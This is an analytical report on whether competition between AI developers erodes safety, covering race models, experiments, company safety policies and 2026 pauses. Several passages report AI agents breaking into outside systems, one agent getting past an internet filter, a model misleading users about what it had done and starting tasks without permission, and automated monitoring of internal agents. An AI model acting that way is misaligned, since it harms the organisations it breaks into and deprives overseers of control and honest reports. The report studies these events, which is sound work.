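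Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so the model seems to imply that states should already be pausing. They may not be pausing partly because leaders don't believe that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If racing brought the same speed with a 1% chance, the two thresholds for equal states would rise to about 38 and 171. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, summits and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. But statements like these commit governments to little, and Trump still dismisses the warnings. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

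The model's "moratorium" is also not quite what the paper's title suggests. When both states pause, one of them still gains supremacy, but does so safely, so the payoffs are those of a careful race. A treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence would remove the chance of supremacy along with the danger, and the model doesn't show that states would accept that.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that describes a "suicide region", compares a state's payoffs from deploying AGI first and second. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs 10, the chance that it is safe is 50%, and everyone loses 200 in a disaster if it is unsafe. The first state can expect 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. The second gains nothing from a safe AGI but suffers the same disaster, so it can expect −100. Going first is better by 40. If everyone loses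 1,000 in a disaster, the payoffs are −460 and −500, and going first is still better by 40. The size of the loss doesn't affect the comparison because both states suffer it equally.

The result gets worse if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own AGI would have a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. That 10-point difference adds 20 to the value of going first if a disaster counts as a loss of 200, and 100 if it counts as a loss of 1,000. A leader who fears AI more can therefore have more reason to hurry. The paper finds this reasoning in public remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

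The calculation compares being first with being second, so it leaves out the case where neither state deploys. Both would then get 0, which is far better than −60. The paper justifies this omission by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. Roussel and colleagues allow the rival to pause, which is why a sufficiently terrible disaster can stop the race in their model. A state that pauses alone can also still win, but with equal capabilities it does so only 18% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%.

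The two papers therefore make different predictions about the effect of a smaller AI disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it could make losing control seem worse and move both states past a threshold. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that it will not deter them, because the benefit of coming first is unchanged. That prediction is plausible if one deployment permanently decides the contest and nobody can observe a rival's preparations. If AI advances through many releases, and a state that slows down can resume when it sees its rival speeding up, waiting is much less risky and Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better.

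### What people do in a race game

In these models, players calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The study recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front won 100 points, and tied companies split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance of a setback was the share of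 rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than its opponent. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points in total, even when the maximum risk is 90%. In the 10% group there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, more than they would get by always choosing Safe.

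The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held up. People did not play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group later. It played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (The caption of one figure gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the rest of the paper support this one.)

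The opponent's last move mattered more. After an opponent played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same in the next round were roughly twice as high, much as in an assurance game.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

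The experiment also leaves out the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is to avoid a shared disaster. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner. Players couldn't hide their progress either. A chief executive deciding whether to delay a release answers to a board and investors, has months to think, and may lose staff or face a lawsuit if the decision goes wrong. The experiment can't show how often such an executive would copy a careless rival.

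### What language models do in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model, across the three risk levels, and compared them with those of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the players chose Unsafe at these rates:

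| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Players with similar averages can play very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, whereas people varied widely at every level.

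In separate races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe with more players, although Armstrong and colleagues' formula might suggest that they would. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the formula.

It is also unclear whether the language models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. Small changes to the instructions also affected its choices. When the researchers gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each move, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%.

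Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker had a much larger effect. In the models the researchers tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because one line of the prompt can change the rates this much, the rates in the table don't show a model's settled attitude to safety, and they are even less useful for predicting what the company that built it would do.

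## What has competition done to safety practice at the AI companies?

The companies' records are better evidence of how developers behave under pressure than any game is, although the companies wrote most of them. They include published safety policies, some information about testing times, and accounts of a series of pauses and delays in 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help build a biological weapon, it would add stricter safeguards before going further. The policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

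The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025 set out what the company would do if it couldn't meet its next safety standard, ASL-3, in time. It would first try quicker substitutes, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It also wouldn't train anything equally capable in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

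Under an existing footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the general promise to pause. It now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists three situations in which its rivals' position affects what it must do:

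| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
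| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless or hard to assess. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, which is the most likely one, because American developers are closely matched and know little about one another's standards. In terms of the assurance game, Anthropic has promised to be careful if it knows that everyone else is, or if it is far enough ahead to do so without losing its lead.

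Anthropic has said that rivals influenced the change. One executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider. But Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so the company made the change in anticipation of it.

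Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A single company might also be unable to build some future safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

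A company without rivals would face the same security problem, but it could wait for a solution and lose only time and revenue. If Anthropic waited, others would train stronger models in the meantime. Competition therefore helps explain why Anthropic was unwilling to be bound by the old promise, though not why the promise was hard to keep.

Companies also relax rules for reasons with no obvious connection to rivals. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its ASL-3 protections into effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those protections had to stop. It said that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly change the risk. That may be right, but the older standard would also have been harder to meet.

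The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think version 3.0 of the policy broke the company's commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth much. The new version does add some obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve it.

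Anthropic also publishes safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, an automated way of finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. But Anthropic says these goals "are not hard commitments", and a company can choose goals it expects to reach.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the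 time.

The clause is much easier to defend for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, an attacker will use that model, and a stricter filter at OpenAI prevents little. With accidents, each careless developer adds to the danger, because a swarm of agents that escapes from one company is no less harmful when another company's swarm has already escaped. And if every developer adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

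Companies copy good practices too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI partly confirms this in its own framework, where it notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI's acknowledgment is better evidence for Amodei's "race to the top" than his account of his own recruiting, because it comes from a rival.

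OpenAI's strictest promise in the 2025 text, which doesn't mention rivals, is to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical, the highest danger level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6 Astra became its first model at that level, for cyber operations. OpenAI released it in September 2026 after a delay, according to Стандарт's Bulgarian report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, and the released version refuses more advanced cyber tasks. The release didn't necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate. That also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the promise slowed OpenAI down.

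### Time to test

It is harder to tell whether competition has shortened testing, because companies rarely publish when each test began and ended. In spring 2025, The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, a 2023 model. These reports are second-hand, but OpenAI's framework from the same spring shows how a company can test more quickly. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests to suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". It therefore runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and uses expert reviews and laboratory studies as periodic checks. If a model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests, OpenAI's internal safety group can recommend that no further action be taken.

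OpenAI says the releases are faster because new reasoning methods add capability with less training. Rivals may still have influenced how quickly it released the results.

In February 2025, Anthropic took extra time to test a model despite pressure to release it quickly. Its safety staff had warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. They took almost a week and found the model less capable than the staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says Amodei called the decision "painful". His use of that word for a delay of less than a week suggests how strong the pressure was.

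A company can have reasons other than haste for testing less often. In October 2024, Anthropic raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

When models improve faster, a company may learn less about what it is building from a test that takes as long as before. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, and says that such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.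 At that rate, the models improve as much during a three-month trial as they did during a six-month trial the year before.

METR's researchers attribute much of the acceleration to help from AI. A monopolist could use the same help, so testing might fall behind even without competition. But a monopolist would lose less by pausing until testing caught up.

Anthropic's plans from November 2026 suggest that it might test for longer if its rivals did the same. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company will experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei's proposals for regulation would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is trying on its own about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone. Competition is the obvious explanation for the difference, though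 Amodei may also think that less careful companies need a longer wait, or want to see how a short one works first.

### The pauses of 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that four leading developers disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its AI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta said a "misconfiguration" during security testing had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. In September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

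OpenAI and Anthropic then held back several projects:

| Announced | What the company held back | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models meant for release | Stronger security and monitoring | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | More safeguards after further breaches | No fixed end |
| September | OpenAI's October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety and honesty tests | Cancelled |
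| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks |

Reports differ on what triggered OpenAI's August pause in training. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, links it to risks OpenAI had found in its then-unreleased model Astra. Стандарт links it to the Hugging Face attack, which involved other models. Both could have contributed. The pause covered only one kind of training, so it was narrower than Miranda's title suggests, and OpenAI released Astra within weeks. OpenAI said it would slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control and safety.

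The trigger for the September pause is also unclear. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. AP instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, although the model wrote better than its predecessor and handled long tasks with less help. It also misled users more often about what it had and hadn't done, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra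 after failed safety tests* (2026) also lists honesty among the failures. OpenAI plans to train the model further and build other GPT-6 models from it, so it can still use much of the work. It also already had an earlier Astra on the market.

Anthropic says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused its November delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety work before the larger transfer now under way.

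Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial". He has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, when rivals may have new models.

### Was competition the cause?

The break-ins could have happened without competition. A company with no rivals could also misconfigure a test, and nobody had much experience containing agents this capable. Four companies made similar mistakes within months of each other, which could mean that they were all hurrying or that they all lacked the same knowledge. Records of skipped checks or overruled warnings would help show which explanation is right.

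Changed beliefs about risk explain much of the restraint that followed. OpenAI learnt in July that its isolation had failed, and it would have had reason to stop and repair it even without rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a leader that thinks the hazard is high enough slows down whatever its rival does. In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, but nine months later Anthropic slowed down for six weeks without that help.

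Public relations may have influenced both the delays and the explanations for weaker promises. OpenAI's pauses followed public embarrassment, and Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares. A company that weakens a promise also has an incentive to blame its rivals, because that sounds better than admitting the promise was expensive.

Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, both cite extensive evidence about whether the company is racing or holding back. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to the company's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its in-house chip team and version 3.0 of its policy. Amodei replied with examples of costly restraint, including the delay of Mythos, and accepted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Anthropic has also said that "you can't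 do safety from second place". If it believes that, racing and restraint are parts of one strategy, and the evidence on either side doesn't show what the company would do without rivals.

To show that competition weakened safety, we would need to know that the same company, with the same models and beliefs about danger, would have kept its pause pledge or tested for longer without rivals. A company without rivals would still have investors who wanted revenue. Some of the pressure on Amodei in February 2025 came from the funding round he was closing, and a monopolist may also have to raise money.

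The evidence that competition has affected safety practice is strongest for the companies' written promises. Anthropic says in its policy that it will delay if it has a significant lead, but it does not promise this in a close race with careless rivals. OpenAI has likewise said it may lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct. These statements are about future behaviour, but companies seldom put such conditions in writing.

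One action that fits Anthropic's policy is its decision to hold back Mythos for about four months when, by Amodei's account, it had a lead of several months. It has so far committed to holding back its next model for only six weeks. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. But Anthropic's two decisions concern different stages of development, and Mythos may have needed more work.

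A developer could provide much better evidence by recording, before each release, how much time its safety staff want for testing and how much they get. If the shortfall grew whenever a rival was about to release a model, competition would be the likely cause. Cost or impatience would be a more likely explanation if the shortfall stayed the same whether the company was ahead or behind.

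## How do the stakes differ between software, cyber operations, science and materials?

The same frontier model may write software, search for security flaws and suggest new drugs, but the advantage of moving fast differs between these fields. In the race models above, competitors give up more safety when the prize is larger and when a small lead decides who wins it. AI research may meet both conditions. A lead in predicting new materials is worth much less, because somebody still has to make the material, test it and build a factory.

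### Software that helps build the next model

In most software, being first is worth a few months of extra sales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares developers by their scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic ranked first, 22 points ahead of OpenAI in fourth. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek was 79 points, which corresponds to about 61%.

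AI research is different because it is largely software work. Researchers write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. A model that speeds up some of this work lets researchers build its successor sooner, and that successor may then do more of the work. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

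In this process, a small lead in capability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and both make one unit of progress a month. A then builds a model that doubles its speed. B reaches the same point three months later, by which time A has made six more units of progress. A is still three months ahead, but the gap in capability has grown from three units to six. The lead in months would also grow if B had too few chips to use the same methods, or shrink if B could buy A's new model or copy how A built it.

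Faster progress also means that a developer gives up more when it delays for safety. If progress has doubled in speed, a developer that stops for six weeks gives up progress that would once have taken twelve weeks.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also reports results from a recurring test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Claude's average improvement rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

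By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because Claude was also the judge, these results may overstate the models' ability.

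Human judgement also limits how much all this help can speed up a company. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the parts of a process that haven't got faster cap its overall speed. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Making 80% of the work eight times faster therefore speeds up the whole job only 3.3 times. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the job would go only five times faster.

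Anthropic's engineers already can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The nonprofit METR read the private version and calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

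In November METR estimated the increase using a combined index of benchmark scores. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

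The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

METR's estimate contradicts Anthropic's August statement less than it seems to. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so if progress is twice as fast, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. A sustained doubling *due to AI* therefore remains unproven, though the evidence for a large effect is much stronger than it was in the summer. In informal polls, employees put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

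The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling to define a "highly capable" model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check this because much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that with public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes restraint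 fragile.

METR's visit only partly solved the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but both would also apply if the company only wanted to protect its lead. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

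Failures in ordinary software mostly harm the people who use it, but AI research that outpaces its supervisors could harm anyone. At any moment in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. According to Raj, it also flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a person. A faster developer has to trust more of this checking to machines or hire many more people to do it.

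### Cyber operations

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in a program, whether to break in or to repair them. A developer therefore can't easily build a model that is excellent at finding flaws for a hospital's security team but useless to a criminal.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. In the first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems. Anthropic says the main limit on cyber defence is now how fast people can repair flaws, because finding them has become much easier.

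In cyber operations, being first gives a large but brief advantage. Suppose a model finds 10,000 flaws and the software's maintainers can repair 500 a week (an invented rate), so they need 20 weeks to repair them all. If a rival's model that can find the same flaws becomes available to everyone after 13 weeks, 3,500 will still be unrepaired. An attacker's advantage is also temporary, because a secret flaw loses its value when the defender repairs it. That can tempt a state to use a flaw before it is repaired.

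This is why a developer might limit access to a model instead of withholding it altogether. The people responsible for vulnerable systems would have had no head start on attackers if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself or released it to everyone at once. A developer that restricts access can give vetted users the full capability and sell the public a version that refuses dangerous requests, so it loses less revenue than it would by delaying the release completely.

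OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber operations. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The rating describes what the model could do without restrictions, so ordinary customers may not be able to use these capabilities.

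Restricted access lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, and a large bank is more likely to get on the list than a volunteer who maintains a small program that the bank relies on. It also works only until a rival offers a similar model with fewer limits. If the rival publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Stanford HAI found that in March 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed model by 3.3% in general chat ability. The gap in hacking ability may differ, but this result gives little reason to expect a long head start.

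Outside experts can measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks more easily than they can measure progress in AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on practice networks, where it is clear whether a model got into the target. But a practice network may lack the staff and alarms that defend a real one, so a success there doesn't show that the same attack would work on a bank. Real attacks are harder to count because victims may not notice them and companies may not report them.

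### Science, where researchers gain by publishing

Scientists compete to be first, but they usually get credit by publishing their findings, which lets rivals check and use them. A company that sells drugs or AI models has more reason to keep its methods private, at least until it has filed a patent.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows the incentives both to share research and to withhold it. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and made its predictions free to use. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. It withheld the code for this version, which its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using to design medicines. Many scientists objected that they couldn't check or build on the work. By the time DeepMind released the code for academic use that November,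 other groups had built similar systems from the published description.

A better prediction takes years to become a treatment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. If discovery takes four years and the regulatory process takes eight, an AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4. A six-month lead in AI would matter very little over that period, and a patent would protect the winner for much longer.

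Amodei wants regulators to accept some AI predictions in place of slow experiments, for example when judging whether a compound is toxic or which doses to test. He worries more that regulators will slow AI's uses in medicine than that they will miss important risks. This is consistent with his call for slower development of frontier models, because existing agencies already test drugs before sale and nobody has comparable powers over those models. His proposal assumes that the predictions will be reliable enough to replace the experiments.

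Biological weapons are the main reason to treat some scientific knowledge differently. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model is rated High if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known threat. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without firm evidence that the system had met that threshold.

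A biological weapon could harm people anywhere, regardless of who made it. Unlike a software flaw, a disease can't be fixed with a patch distributed within hours. Defenders would therefore need a much longer head start in biology than in cyber operations, which strengthens the case for withholding particular capabilities. But outsiders can't always tell whether a company is withholding a result because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

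### From a predicted material to a factory

A new battery or solar panel often depends on a new material. An AI model can propose a chemical composition and predict whether its atoms would form a stable crystal. A faster model helps most with this first step. Chemists then have to find a way to make the material, confirm that they made what they intended, and test whether it is useful. Engineers must still produce it cheaply and at consistent quality, and show that it lasts.

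In 2023 Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that their system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they predicted were stable. Other researchers had independently made only 736 of the structures. Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the claims in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A stable crystal may closely resemble a known one or have no useful property.

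A robot laboratory could make predicted materials faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that one in California, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials. The robots had made powders very quickly, but the software had trouble identifying them. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab had probably made known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than predicted.

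Some of the evidence about the economic benefits is also in doubt. A widely discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

Even a real discovery can take many years to reach customers. Researchers reported the first solar cells made with perovskites, a family of crystals, in 2009. The cells became very efficient in the laboratory but broke down too quickly outdoors, and Oxford PV did not ship what it called the first commercial panels using them until 2024. The country that makes a discovery also doesn't always get the industry. A team at the University of Texas identified lithium iron phosphate as a battery material in the 1990s, but Chinese manufacturers now dominate its production because factories, suppliers and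 experience mattered more than being first in the laboratory.

Both governments nevertheless want AI to speed up this work. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which would connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. Its priorities include critical materials, nuclear energy and biotechnology. The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate an initial version of the platform on at least one problem. The department can meet that deadline with a working research system, which is much easier to produce than a material that a factory can use. China's cabinet, the State Council, put science first among the areas in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan and asked for closer links between basic research, engineering and products. Given what happened with lithium iron phosphate, China may gain more from those links than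 from a slightly better model.

New materials take a long time to develop, so a developer or state has little to gain by skipping safety checks on the model that proposes them. If a new battery catches fire, the harm falls mainly on workers and customers, and regulators and courts have long experience with dangerous products. The argument for racing is much stronger when the same model can also speed up AI research. A government that describes its whole AI programme as a source of better batteries and medicines may obscure that difference.

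### The four fields compared

AI research has its own row because its stakes are so different from those of other software.

| Field | What being first is worth | How quickly rivals copy | Who bears the harm | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Months of extra sales | Within months | Mostly users and customers | A lot, once the product is on sale |
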